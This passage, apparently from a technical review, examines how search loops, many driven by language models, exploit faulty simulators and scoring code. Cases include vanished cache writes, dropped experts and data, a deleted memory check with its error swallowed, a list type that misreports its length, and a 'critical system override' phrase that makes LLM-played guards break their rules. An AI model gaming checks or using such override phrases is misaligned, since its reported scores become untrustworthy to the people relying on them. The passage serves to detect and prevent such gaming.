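| Design | Panel area allowed (multiple of the flat plate) | Daily energy (mW·h) | Relative to flat plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plate | 1 | 1012.3 | 1.00 |
| Tilted sawtooth | 3 | 1837.8 | 1.82 |
| High table | 3 | 2011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (from 2012) | 5 | 2265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a central fin | 5 | 2330.5 | 2.30 |
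| Tilted waffle | 20 | 2314.1 | 2.29 |

The best design is a box that opens to the south, with a partition running north to south down the middle. It produces 2.3 times as much as the flat plate, compared with about 4 times for the levitating designs, although the first search may have had a different area limit. It produces only 2.9% more than the open cube. The high table, which has an east wall, a west wall and a flat roof, is arguably more useful, because it produces 89% as much as the cube with 40% less panel. All of these designs save roof space but need more panel than the flat plate for the same output. Per square metre of panel, the high table produces about two-thirds as much as the flat plate, and the box less than half.

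The 2.9% lead is open to doubt. The cavity is the highest scorer from a search of 200 candidates, while the cube is a single design drawn by a person, so the optimiser's curse inflates only the cavity's score. The simulator also omits wiring losses. This may favour the cavity, whose partition is in shade for part of the day, but the cube's walls shade each other too, so the omission could increase or decrease the lead.

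The waffle had four times the cavity's area allowance and still produced slightly less energy, which Brenner and colleagues read as a hint of a physical ceiling. There may be a ceiling, but this result is weak evidence for one, because the cavity would also have been legal under the larger allowance. The best design under that allowance must therefore produce at least the cavity's 2330.5 mW·h, and the search did not find it.

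The preprint does not say how many exploits occurred, so nobody can calculate how often the language model wrote one. It also has no control search that uses another kind of proposer with the same simulator. The closest substitute is an earlier genetic search on solar panels. Nobody built any of the winning designs.

The dimensions are also inconsistent. The box is 10 m high in the text and 20 m in the prompt. The results probably used the prompt's figure, because an open cube on a 20 m base has to be 20 m tall. The text limits the panels to 800 m², twice the area of the roof, but the reported searches allow three, five and twenty times the roof's area. The reported outputs are also far too small for a building. By the study's formula, a flat plate 20 m square would peak at about 40 kilowatts, while the reported 122.7 milliwatts fits a plate about 35 mm wide. The ratios between designs still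 hold if every run used the same scale, but the account of the slivers is harder to judge, because a 1 mm gap is 1/20,000 of the width of a 20 m structure and nearly 3% of the width of a 35 mm one.

### Exploits with a known right answer

In mathematics, the best possible score is sometimes known, so an exploit can be obvious from the score alone. Georgiev and colleagues found one in the first problem they gave AlphaEvolve, which concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap at any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the function's total area. Mathematicians had already proved that this score cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the areas by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. Every attempt ended with a highly irregular function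 that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

They did not go back to this problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant over intervals of fixed length. The area under a step function is a simple sum, so a candidate cannot exploit gaps between sampled points. On a related problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve used step functions to improve the best known bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. Restricting the candidates removed the loophole and still allowed a new result, but this approach works only if the restricted set contains good solutions.

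A second case concerns networks of points joined by lines. A known curve gives the smallest share of all possible triangles that a network can contain, given its share of all possible lines. To see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve, Georgiev and colleagues asked it for 100 networks, plotted each network as a single point, connected neighbouring points with straight segments and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. The true curve is made of arcs that bulge upwards, so a segment between two points on the same arc runs below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the segments cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made the area smaller than the area under the true curve.

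Every network in that answer was genuine, but the scoring code made a wrong assumption about the space between them. Georgiev and colleagues fixed this using a proof that, as the share of lines grows, the minimum share of triangles never falls and never rises more than three times as fast. They replaced the straight joins with a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve can never lie above these lines, so the new score could make a set of networks look worse than it was but never better. AlphaEvolve then converged on the right curve.

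Georgiev and colleagues used the same idea in a problem that resembles a physical simulation. The task is to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two bends. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements and often failed, so they divided the solid into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, which is less than 2% below their best estimate of 1.84 and still larger than the two earlier candidates, at about 1.74 and 1.77.

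The researchers closed some loopholes in advance. In a search for seven infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, nearly parallel cylinders could have let the search exploit numerical inaccuracies, so the scoring code required every contact to lie within a cube of side 100.

AlphaEvolve did not exploit every tolerance available to it. In one test, the task was to build a stack of blocks that leaned as far as possible over the edge of a table. For each block that carried others, the balance check allowed the weight above to pass the block's edge by a small tolerance, which a program could have used to gain extra overhang. AlphaEvolve's program put the weight exactly at the edge, then moved the whole stack back by twice the tolerance to be safe. But AlphaEvolve reached the correct formula after one or two rounds, so selection had little time to favor any other approach.

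### A simulator that penalises the honest answer

Georgiev and colleagues also tried a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played three guards. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers truthfully only about the prize behind door A. The candidate program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. The top prize was $110.

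AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It scored only $83, because the models playing the guards made mistakes on questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether P is true, would you say yes?" Clearer wordings raised the score to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried questions meant to make the guards abandon their roles. The final version, which announced a "critical system override" and told the guard to answer truthfully from now on, scored the full $110.

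This is a model-error exploit in a simulator made of language models. A guard that kept to its rules would ignore the announcement, and the strategy would fail. Unusually, the right answer came first, and the simulator scored it too low. So an error that lowers a score can still lead to an exploit. Here the error left a $27 shortfall that only better wording or an exploit could recover, and better wording recovered $11.

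A similar thing happened in a game where a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap model that knew it. The best programs became good at tricking the model into revealing the formula. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the model's answers to "yes" or "no" and treated anything else as "yes". This stopped the model from revealing the formula, but many of its answers were still wrong.

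### Robots with a trained controller

Robot design adds another search inside the loop. A robot's body can't be scored until something moves it, so each candidate body needs a controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of methods that design body and controller together, write the problem as

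$$\omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega} R(\pi^*, \omega) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} R(\pi, \omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is a body, $\pi$ is a controller and $R$ is the performance of the pair. The inner search trains the best controller for one body, and the outer search compares bodies by how well their trained controllers perform. Even a small change to the body can make the old controller useless, so evaluating a new body typically requires training a controller from scratch.

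If both searches use the same simulator, either can find a fault in it. For example, a physics engine might push a foot out of the ground too hard whenever the foot has sunk in slightly. A controller could learn to stamp at the angle that gives the biggest push, or the outer search could settle on a thin, pointed foot that sinks in at every step, so that even an ordinary walk gets the extra push. The two searches can also combine to produce a body that makes the fault easy to trigger and a controller that triggers it.

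The inner search also makes triggering the fault much more likely. Suppose that one simulated trial in 100,000 triggers it by accident. Testing 200 bodies once each would have only a 0.2% chance of triggering it. If each body's controller trains for 10,000 trials, the chance is about 10% for a single body and practically 100% for the whole search. Training then reinforces whatever the controller did in that trial. The inner search therefore selects for error before the outer search receives a score, and the outer search selects for it again when it chooses the best body.

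A good body can also get a low score because its controller trained badly, and the loop may then discard it for one that is easier to control. This makes scores harder to interpret, although it is not an exploit. A sudden jump in score could come from a better body, a luckier training run or a fault in the physics.

Eureka, which researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, keeps the robot's body fixed and has the language model write the reward function, the code that scores the controller during training. The loop then scores each reward function by how well the trained controller performs the actual task in simulation. A controller that exploits a badly written reward will usually do poorly at the task, so the loop drops that reward function. This check does not catch faults in the physics engine, which can raise the task score too because the same simulator trains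 the controller and produces that score.

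## Exploits of rules that the simulator or scoring code does not enforce

The levitating solar panels got high scores because nobody had coded a rule requiring support. A rule can also be in the code and still have no effect, as Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in processor design. Their system, *ArchAgent*, connects AlphaEvolve to ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator, and searches for better ways to manage a processor's cache.

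### Caches and recorded programs

A processor can carry out many instructions in the time main memory takes to deliver one piece of data, so it keeps copies of some data in caches, which are smaller and faster. The simulated processor has three levels of cache. The last-level cache holds 2 MiB and is the last one checked before main memory. Data moves between the levels in blocks, typically of 64 bytes.

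A full cache has to evict an old block to make room for a new one, and its replacement policy chooses which one. The simplest common policy, "least recently used" or LRU, evicts the block that the program has gone longest without using. Mockingjay, the best published policy when ArchAgent started, predicts when the program will next need each block and evicts the one whose predicted use is furthest away. ArchAgent gave Mockingjay's source code to two of Google's Gemini models as the starting program. ArchAgent broadly followed the rules of the second Cache Replacement Championship, a 2017 competition, which fixed the processor and the storage that a policy may use.

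ChampSim is a trace-driven simulator. Somebody first runs a real program and records its instructions and the memory addresses they use. ChampSim then replays the recording, or trace, and calculates how many clock cycles it would take on the simulated processor. The result is a number of instructions per cycle (IPC). For each trace, the scoring code computes

$$\frac{\mathrm{IPC}_{\text{policy}}}{\mathrm{IPC}_{\text{LRU}}}$$

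and the candidate's score is the geometric mean of these ratios, over 19 benchmarks in the main search. During the search, ArchAgent replayed at most 100 million instructions of each trace so that a run finished within an hour. The final check used a billion instructions, which could take more than 12 hours for a single trace.

### The writes that vanished

When a program changes a value, the new value at first exists only in the caches nearest the processor core. Later the second-level cache evicts the modified block and passes it to the last-level cache, which may have to evict another block to make room. Eventually the modified block goes to main memory.

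A policy can also bypass the last-level cache, which means leaving a block out of it. This is a normal technique for blocks that the program has only read, because main memory still has a copy. A modified block is the only up-to-date copy, so a processor that keeps it out of the cache has to send it to memory instead. ChampSim has no code for this. It has only an assertion, a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. A simplified sketch of the logic, which is not ChampSim's actual code, looks like this:

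```
victim = policy.find_victim(block)
if victim == BYPASS:
    assert(block.type != WRITE)
    return          # leave the block out of the cache
```

Programmers mostly use assertions to catch their own mistakes during development, and a compiler can leave them out to make the program faster. ChampSim's optimised build, which Gupta and colleagues needed because their simulations were so slow, leaves out this assertion. Without it, the sketch drops a modified block like any other bypassed block, even though that block holds the only copy of the new data.

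In an early experiment, the search produced a policy, Policy12, that bypassed writes. Each bypass improved simulated performance because the cache kept a block that the program might need again and main memory received one fewer block. The simulated memory can transfer 25.6 gigabytes per second, so a 64-byte write occupies it for 2.5 nanoseconds. A write that never reaches memory frees that time for reads that the processor is waiting for.

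Policy12 appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3%, or by 4% with prefetching, in which the processor fetches data before the program requests it. The table compares these apparent gains with those of Policy31, which Gupta and colleagues present as their real result, and with Mockingjay's lead over an earlier policy, Hawkeye.

| Policy | Compared with | Gain without prefetching | Gain with prefetching |
|---|---|---|---|
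| Mockingjay | Hawkeye | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Policy31 | Mockingjay | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Policy12 (false score) | Mockingjay | 3% | 4% |

The false gain was about four times the real one, but it was still plausible. New policies in this field typically improve on earlier winners by 1% to 3%, so a 4% gain would have looked unusually good. The false circle-packing scores of more than ten billion were much easier to spot.

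Policy31 took 18 days of searching, and people can check the explanation for its gain. It keeps a two-bit counter for each block and protects blocks that the program uses often. It also adjusts how readily it bypasses the cache based on how often the cache lacks data the program needs. Gupta and colleagues switched its features on one at a time and found that these two features account for 0.8 points of the gain with prefetching. Since bypassing is also part of a good policy, the edit that led to Policy12 may have been small, perhaps just a bypass condition that no longer excluded writes.

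### Why the simulation showed nothing wrong

A trace contains addresses, but the simulator does not compute with the data stored there. Suppose a program changes a bank balance from 100 to 70, and later reads it to decide whether to approve a payment of 90. On a real chip that lost the write, the program would read 100 and approve the payment. In ChampSim, the later read misses the cache, and the simulator adds the time for a trip to main memory. It then replays the next recorded instruction, which refuses the payment because the program read 70 during recording. The replay always follows the correct path, whatever the policy has done to the data.

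Gupta and colleagues write that there was no further way to detect the problem because the simulator does not model whether a computation is correct. They are right that the program's output could not reveal it, but the broader claim is probably too strong. Every modified block that leaves the second-level cache has to end up in the last-level cache or in main memory, and under Policy12 some blocks reached neither. Comparing counts of blocks in and out could have revealed the loss.

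The team caught the exploit by manual inspection, according to Vijay Janapa Reddi, a Harvard computer engineer writing on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. He points out that the same process produced a real mechanism and a broken measurement, and that a reviewer could not have used the scores to tell which was which. The team was unusually well placed to notice the exploit because one member, Akanksha Jain, had helped develop Mockingjay.

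Policy12 is both a missing-rule exploit, because the running evaluator never checked for bypassed writes, and a model-error exploit, because the simulator then modeled a memory system in which data disappears. The fault could be repaired either by restoring the check and rejecting any policy that bypasses a write, or by making ChampSim send bypassed writes to memory. With the second repair, Policy12 would become a legal design and might keep part of its lead. Gupta and colleagues do not report a corrected score for Policy12, so it is unknown how much of the 4% came from the fault.

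They recommend simulators that are better verified or closer to the actual hardware. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with ArchAgent, describes a framework for building design loops of this kind. The framework can evaluate a detailed circuit-level description of a processor by running real programs on it. Data has real values in such a simulation, so a lost write would usually corrupt a result or crash the program. In one of the paper's projects, a language model added new instructions to a processor design, and the modified processor then successfully ran more than 25 trillion instructions of a standard benchmark suite. This is good evidence that the processor worked, but *CHIA* does not test whether this kind of evaluator stops exploits in a long search, because its section on evolutionary search explains how to build the loop and gives no search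 results.

### A size limit that depends on the candidate's own report

ArchAgent's evaluator also did not enforce the competition's limit on the storage that a policy may use for its own records. The prompt gave a strict limit of 48 KB and threatened disqualification for exceeding it, but the evaluator did not measure storage. Storage is difficult to measure from simulator code, where a 64-bit variable may stand for a three-bit counter on the real chip. Gupta and colleagues found that the language models occasionally ignored instructions, and that some candidates bypassed the competition's constraints or were unrealistic as hardware. They checked final candidates by hand.

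In *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) partly automated this check. The new version still uses ChampSim but designs prefetchers, the components that predict which data a program will need next. Each candidate must include a function, `prefetcher_size()`, that returns the number of bytes the design would occupy. The evaluator compares this number with the competition's limits (32, 128 and 256 KB for the three cache levels) and rejects any design over the limit without scoring its performance.

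The language model also writes `prefetcher_size()`, so a candidate could add a table, leave it out of the sum and still pass, which would exploit the scoring code. The prompt tells the model to "truthfully report" the size and warns that false reports will lead to rejection. Gonzalez and colleagues also had other language models judge whether the size functions matched the designs, and they report that the proposer updated both faithfully. But the judging was done offline, so it probably did not stop an under-reported design from becoming a parent during the search, and they give no error rate for the judges.

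They checked the final design by hand. Its reported sizes are 31.1, 110.0 and 230.3 KB, all within the limits, and it outperforms the competition's human-designed winner by 0.3%. The manual check matters because, with a lead that small, a table missing from the count could decide which design wins.

The two main changes in *ArchAgent v2* are the size check and a search that improves one cache level at a time. Neither concerns the assertion about bypassed writes. A prefetcher probably could not have exploited the old loophole anyway, because the replacement policy, not the prefetcher, controls what the cache keeps.

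### Experts with no work

Policy12 got faster by losing some of the work it was supposed to do. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the same thing happening in a search for a load balancer. They tested three open-source loops, OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, on ten problems in computer systems.

The load balancer serves a mixture-of-experts model, a language model in which many smaller networks, called experts, share the work. The model picks a few experts to process each token (a word or part of a word). The experts are spread across different graphics processors (GPUs), and some are used much more than others, so one GPU can be overloaded while the rest are idle. The load balancer makes extra copies, or replicas, of heavily used experts and decides which GPU holds each one. It has to do this again whenever the pattern of requests changes, so it also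 needs to be fast.

The evaluator was a simulator of 168 lines that replayed changing loads from two collections of text, one of conversations and one of school mathematics problems. It measured how long the load balancer took to rearrange the experts, and it calculated a balance factor:

$$\text{balance} = \frac{\text{average number of tokens per GPU}}{\text{number of tokens on the busiest GPU}}$$

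A factor of 1 means that every GPU has the same load. The score gave equal weight to the balance factor and to speed.

One program achieved a high balance by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts, which would leave about eight in a layer of 256. To see how this could raise the score, suppose four GPUs receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens. The balance factor is the average load divided by the largest, so it is 25/40, or 0.63. Now suppose the program keeps only four experts that receive 10 tokens each and puts one on each GPU. If the simulator counts only the tokens of experts with nonzero weight, every GPU has 10 tokens and the factor is a perfect 1, although no GPU holds the experts needed for the other 60 tokens. The program would probably also run faster, because it has fewer experts to place.

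Cheng and colleagues added the missing rule, that every expert must have at least one replica, after they found the exploit. Earlier in the same paper, they argue that systems problems suit these loops because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. The replica rule was also easy to check, but the evaluator did not initially include it.

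The search also produced a legitimate improvement. The starting program took 693 milliseconds, a private version from a leading AI company took 19.5, and a program found by ShinkaEvolve took 1.51, all with a balance factor of 0.66. ShinkaEvolve's program sorts the experts by load and assigns them to the GPUs in rounds, reversing direction after each one, instead of searching for the least busy GPU every time.

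Another of the ten problems, Cloudcast, was to copy data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the route, but the loop let it rewrite the whole file. Some programs left out part of the data, which cut the cost by 90%. No legitimate program beat the published algorithm for this problem, so without inspection the exploit would have looked like the search's only success.

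Scores for speed or cost are especially open to this kind of exploit because they are valid only if every candidate does the same amount of work. Policy12 dropped writes, the load balancer dropped experts and the Cloudcast programs dropped data. In each case, the evaluator scored the work that remained without checking whether any had been skipped.

### Rules that only carry a penalty

Scoring code can check a rule and still enforce it too weakly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of AlphaEvolve users, quotes a mathematician who wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. AlphaEvolve made little progress. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suspected that the score gave it too little guidance, because a set of cuts that missed a few edges earned no credit for the edges it did cut. They discussed giving partial credit and a fairly high penalty for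 each missed edge.

If the penalty is too small, an incomplete answer can outscore a complete one. Suppose the score drops by one point for each hyperplane and by 0.01 points for each missed edge, and removing one hyperplane leaves 50 edges uncut. The incomplete answer then gains one point and loses only half a point, so it beats the complete one. A penalty of 0.03 points per edge would reverse the order. The mathematician also pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them, so a near miss might not lead towards a solution. Some users wanted the best score without violations to be reported separately, which would let the search use partial credit without presenting an illegal candidate as the winner.

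### Exploits of the scoring code

Some programs interfere with the check itself. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a problem called Prism, where the aim was to place several AI models on GPUs at the lowest cost. Each GPU has limited memory, and a variable in the program file held the limit. OpenEvolve let the language model rewrite the whole file, and the new version no longer contained the variable. Using a variable that doesn't exist normally causes an error that stops the program, but the new version also caught the error and carried on. In outline, the effect was like this:

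```
try:
    if memory_used > GPU_MEMORY_LIMIT:
        reject(placement)
except NameError:      # the limit no longer exists
    pass
```

The comparison with the limit never succeeds, so the program accepts every placement, even those that could not fit on a real GPU. In another problem, about teams of cooperating language models, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the full task. Cheng and colleagues say that such exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits, but they publish no counts.

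Protecting the evaluator's file does not remove the problem, because a candidate can also mislead the evaluator through the answer it returns. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports an example from AlphaEvolve, which cannot edit the evaluation function. One user found that a program had created its own type of list and changed the meaning of its length. The study does not print the program, but a few lines of Python are enough to do this:

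```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000

def construct():
    return Points([(0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3)])
```

If an evaluator is written for ordinary lists but doesn't check that it has received one, a program can exploit it without changing it by returning a list-like object that contains its own code. For example, suppose the task is to place as many points as possible without putting any two too close together. When the evaluator loops over the object to check distances, the object supplies three well-separated points. When the evaluator then counts the points with Python's `len` function, the object returns 1,000.

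The problems in this study were mathematical and involved no simulator. The same trick could still work on a physical simulator if the scoring code accepts Python objects from a candidate and uses the size they report without checking it.

### What AlphaEvolve's users encountered

The participants were 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. Each had a 45-minute introduction to AlphaEvolve and then used it on research problems they chose. Over three months they created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed participants for 45 to 60 minutes each after three or four weeks of active use, and also collected experiment logs and messages from a shared discussion channel. Two researchers independently sorted the interviews and messages into themes,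 then resolved their differences.

The interface included a critique agent, a language model that looked for weaknesses in an experiment. Its prompt listed the exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had encountered during development. Users could run the starting program and the evaluator in a test environment, read the agent's warnings and change the set-up before starting a search that might last several days.

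According to the study, the critique agent was effective at finding common exploits in advance, and users said it helped them find flaws in their evaluators more quickly. Unsurprisingly, exploits were still common once the searches were running, since the agent's list covered only patterns the team already knew. One participant said that runs that seemed to be doing well had often turned out to be cheating.

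The study does not report how many of the 2,300 experiments produced exploits, how many the critique agent prevented, or how often its warnings were wrong. It also had no comparison group without the agent. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve, and they acknowledge that they have limited evidence for how well their diagnostic tools work. The interviews are still useful first-hand evidence that exploits were a regular nuisance in real research, not only in demonstrations designed to provoke them.

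Participants adapted by running short searches first. They watched the score, looked at pictures of the best constructions, and stopped a run when its progress seemed false. Then they changed the evaluator and started again. They ran searches lasting several days only after several rounds of this.

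## Exploits found by optimisers that work directly on parameters

Optimisers working on a direct encoding also find exploits, even though they can only change numbers with fixed meanings, such as a thickness, a density or the strength of a connection in a neural network. A program has more ways to exploit a simulator, such as deleting a variable or returning a list whose reported length is wrong.

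Many of the famous exploits come from searches that did not work directly on parameters. In one, Karl Sims's simulated creatures fell over instead of learning to walk. Their encoding was indirect, because a compact set of rules generated their bodies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case among 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 more from machine learning. Both groups of researchers chose stories because they were surprising, so the collections do not show how often exploits happen.

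### Checkerboards in topology optimisation

Topology optimisation arranges the material in a part, such as a bracket, to make it as stiff as possible for its weight. The engineer divides the available space into small elements, and the optimiser gives each one a density from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). A design with 5,400 elements is therefore a list of 5,400 numbers. The simulator, a finite element program, calculates how far points called nodes move under load and interpolates the movement between them. The simplest square elements have nodes only at their corners.

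The optimiser usually has no pool of candidates. It calculates how much the stiffness would change if each density rose slightly, then moves material to where it helps most. In a popular method called SIMP, the stiffness of an element with density $\rho$ is

$$E(\rho) = \rho^{\,p}E_0$$

where $E_0$ is the stiffness of solid material and $p$ is often 3. An element at half density then uses half the material for an eighth of the stiffness, which pushes the optimiser towards elements that are either solid or empty.

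Without further precautions, parts of the design often turn into a checkerboard of solid and empty elements. According to Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, two studies from 1995 and 1996, the first by Díaz and Sigmund, showed that the simulator was overestimating the stiffness of this pattern. Sigmund and Petersson also recall that engineers once took the checkerboards for a kind of optimal microstructure, which was a reasonable guess because adding more holes without changing the weight generally does make a structure more efficient.

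The solid squares of a real checkerboard touch only at their corners, and a contact with no area can't carry a load. In the simulation, however, two squares that touch at a corner share a node, and forces pass through it. When a large checkerboard plate is stretched, the two solid squares on opposite sides of each node away from the edges pull on it with equal and opposite forces. The nodes therefore move, and the solid squares deform, exactly as they would in a solid plate. Since half the squares are solid, the simulated plate has half the stiffness of a solid one in every direction.

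The table compares this with other ways of using half the material. A solid plate has a stiffness of 1, and $p$ is 3.

| Arrangement | Stiffness when pulled horizontally | Stiffness when pulled vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Every element at density 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Solid horizontal bars with gaps between them | 0.5 | 0 |
| Checkerboard, simulated with four-node elements | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Real checkerboard | about 0 | about 0 |

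Where a part carries load in two directions, the simulated checkerboard therefore beats both alternatives. Each element of the checkerboard is either solid or empty, as the engineer wanted, so every number in it is ordinary, but it is still a model-error exploit. If $p$ were 1, an evenly half-dense plate would have a stiffness of 0.5 and tie with the checkerboard. The penalty that engineers use to get buildable designs therefore also gives the checkerboard its advantage over intermediate densities.

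Re-scoring the finished design on a finer mesh would expose the error. If each square were divided into sixteen smaller elements, the material near the corners could deform more freely and the calculated stiffness would fall. Repeating the search on the finer mesh would not fix the problem by itself, because the optimiser can build a new checkerboard out of the smaller elements.

### How filters remove checkerboards

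Sigmund and Petersson compare several remedies for checkerboards. They advise against smoothing the picture of the finished design, as some software does, because it ignores the underlying problem. Elements with eight or nine nodes model the pattern better but take much more computation. With SIMP, these elements prevent checkerboards only if $p$ is low enough, below 2.29 in one example.

The usual remedy is a filter. Sigmund's version, from 1994, changes the sensitivities, which are the numbers that tell the optimiser how much each density matters. If $f$ is the quantity to minimise, the filter replaces the sensitivity of element $k$ with

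$$\frac{1}{\rho_k\sum_i H_i}\sum_i H_i\,\rho_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho_i}, \qquad H_i = r - \mathrm{dist}(k,i)$$

where the sums cover all elements whose centres lie within a distance $r$ of the centre of $k$. Nearby elements count most.

Suppose a checkerboard is filtered with a radius of 1.5 element widths, and its empty squares have a density of 0.01 because SIMP needs a value slightly above zero. Before filtering, a solid square has sensitivity $S$ and an empty one has almost none. The filter reduces the solid square's sensitivity to 0.48$S$ and raises the empty square's to about 52$S$, mostly because the formula divides by the square's own small density. The optimiser then gains far more by filling the empty squares than by keeping the solid ones, so the pattern breaks up.

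The filter changes the direction of the search but not the simulator, which would still overrate a checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson stress that the method is purely heuristic, and say of this whole class of methods that "one simply produces pictures that people want to see". The filter works well in practice. Its radius also sets a minimum width for bars, which helps with manufacturing but rules out thin bars that might have been useful.

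Some of the theory has since been worked out. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) explains that suitable restrictions on the design guarantee that checkerboards can't persist as the elements shrink. One such restriction is a density filter, which averages neighbouring densities instead of sensitivities.

Another remedy is to change the shape of the elements. In a honeycomb mesh, any two hexagons that touch share a whole edge, so solid elements can't be joined only at a corner. *HoneyTop90* (2022) compared square and hexagonal elements on a standard beam problem, without filters and with $p$ = 3. The square elements produced checkerboards on both meshes tested, and the hexagons produced none.

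Engineers still have to take one of these precautions. *STORX* (2026), a software framework for structural design, illustrates its density filter with an L-shaped bracket that develops checkerboards when the filter is off.

### A lens twenty metres thick

A single extreme value can also be enough for an exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a search by Gagné and colleagues for optical lens systems. The winning system outperformed two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

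This is a missing-rule exploit. The calculated path of the light may have been correct, but nobody had specified a maximum thickness. The case is weaker evidence than the checkerboards because Lehman and colleagues do not describe the encoding. Lens designers normally search over thicknesses, curvatures and spacings, which would make the encoding direct.

The same uncertainty applies to another of their cases, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. Presumably nobody had tested the model at a distance of zero, since real atoms never get that close. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

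### The robot that walked on its elbows

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes a six-legged walking robot whose controller is a list of 36 numbers, six for each leg. They set the size, timing and duty cycle of repeated joint movements, where the duty cycle is the share of each cycle that a joint spends in its higher position.

The researchers wanted a large collection of different gaits, so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. They used MAP-Elites to keep the fastest simulated gait of each type. They defined the types by how much of the time each of the six feet touched the ground, which the simulator checked every 30 milliseconds. One type required all six feet to stay off the ground throughout. The team thought this was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the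 air.

Lehman and colleagues list this gait as a valid solution, and they are probably right. The speed did not depend on a known fault in the physics, and the gait might be useful for a robot with six broken feet. But the 2014 paper describes the measurement as the share of time that each *leg* touches the ground, and an elbow is part of a leg. If the designers meant the whole leg, the simulator recorded no contact while the legs were carrying the robot, and the gait should be classed as an exploit.

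### A controller trained inside a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) replaced a simulator with a neural network that had learned to imitate it. The simulator was a video game in which monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the network on recordings of 10,000 games played at random, and it learned to predict what would happen next and whether the player would die.

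They then trained a controller entirely inside this learned game. It had 1,088 weights and chose only whether to move left, move right or stay put. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES tuned the weights. In each round it drew 64 sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, scored each set over 16 games, and shifted the distribution towards the best sets.

In early experiments, the controller exploited errors in a learned surrogate of the game, using two tricks that don't work in the real game. In some simulated games, it moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear.

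The controller's inputs probably made these tricks easier to find. Of the 1,088 numbers it received, 64 described the current picture and the other 1,024 were the internal state of the learned game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see the game engine's memory instead of just the screen. A controller with that information can respond to the internal states that precede a fireball, even if nothing on the screen has changed.

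To make exploitation harder, they added randomness. The network predicts several possible futures with different probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how it chooses among them. At a low temperature, it almost always picks the most likely one. If a new fireball has a 1 in 20 chance at the normal temperature of 1, the usual formula reduces this to less than one in a trillion at 0.1. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely events more common. The table gives the average scores of controllers trained at different temperatures.

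| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, random play scored 210 in the real game. A researcher who saw only the scores in the learned game would have chosen the controller with the worst real score. Extra randomness helped because a trick that needs a precise response from the network fails when the response varies, but too much randomness made the learned game so hard that the controller learned less.

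In the first row, at a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so any set of weights would have scored nearly 2,100. The simulator was badly wrong, but its error raised every candidate's score equally, so the search had nothing to exploit. The behaviour that Ha and Schmidhuber saw is stronger evidence of exploitation, but they do not say how many controllers showed it.

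The difference between 1.00 and 1.15 is also less certain than it looks. The standard deviation across games was more than 500 in both cases, though over 100 games the gap is still about three standard errors. But the table appears to give results for only one trained controller per temperature, and another training run might have produced a different order. Choosing 1.15 also required scores from the real game, and equivalent scores are harder to get in many design problems.

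Evolution strategies have also exploited a bug in an original game, rather than in a learned model of one. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a neural network to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The network found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without making the game advance to the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. The game's original developers did not know about the bug.

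### A radio instead of an oscillator

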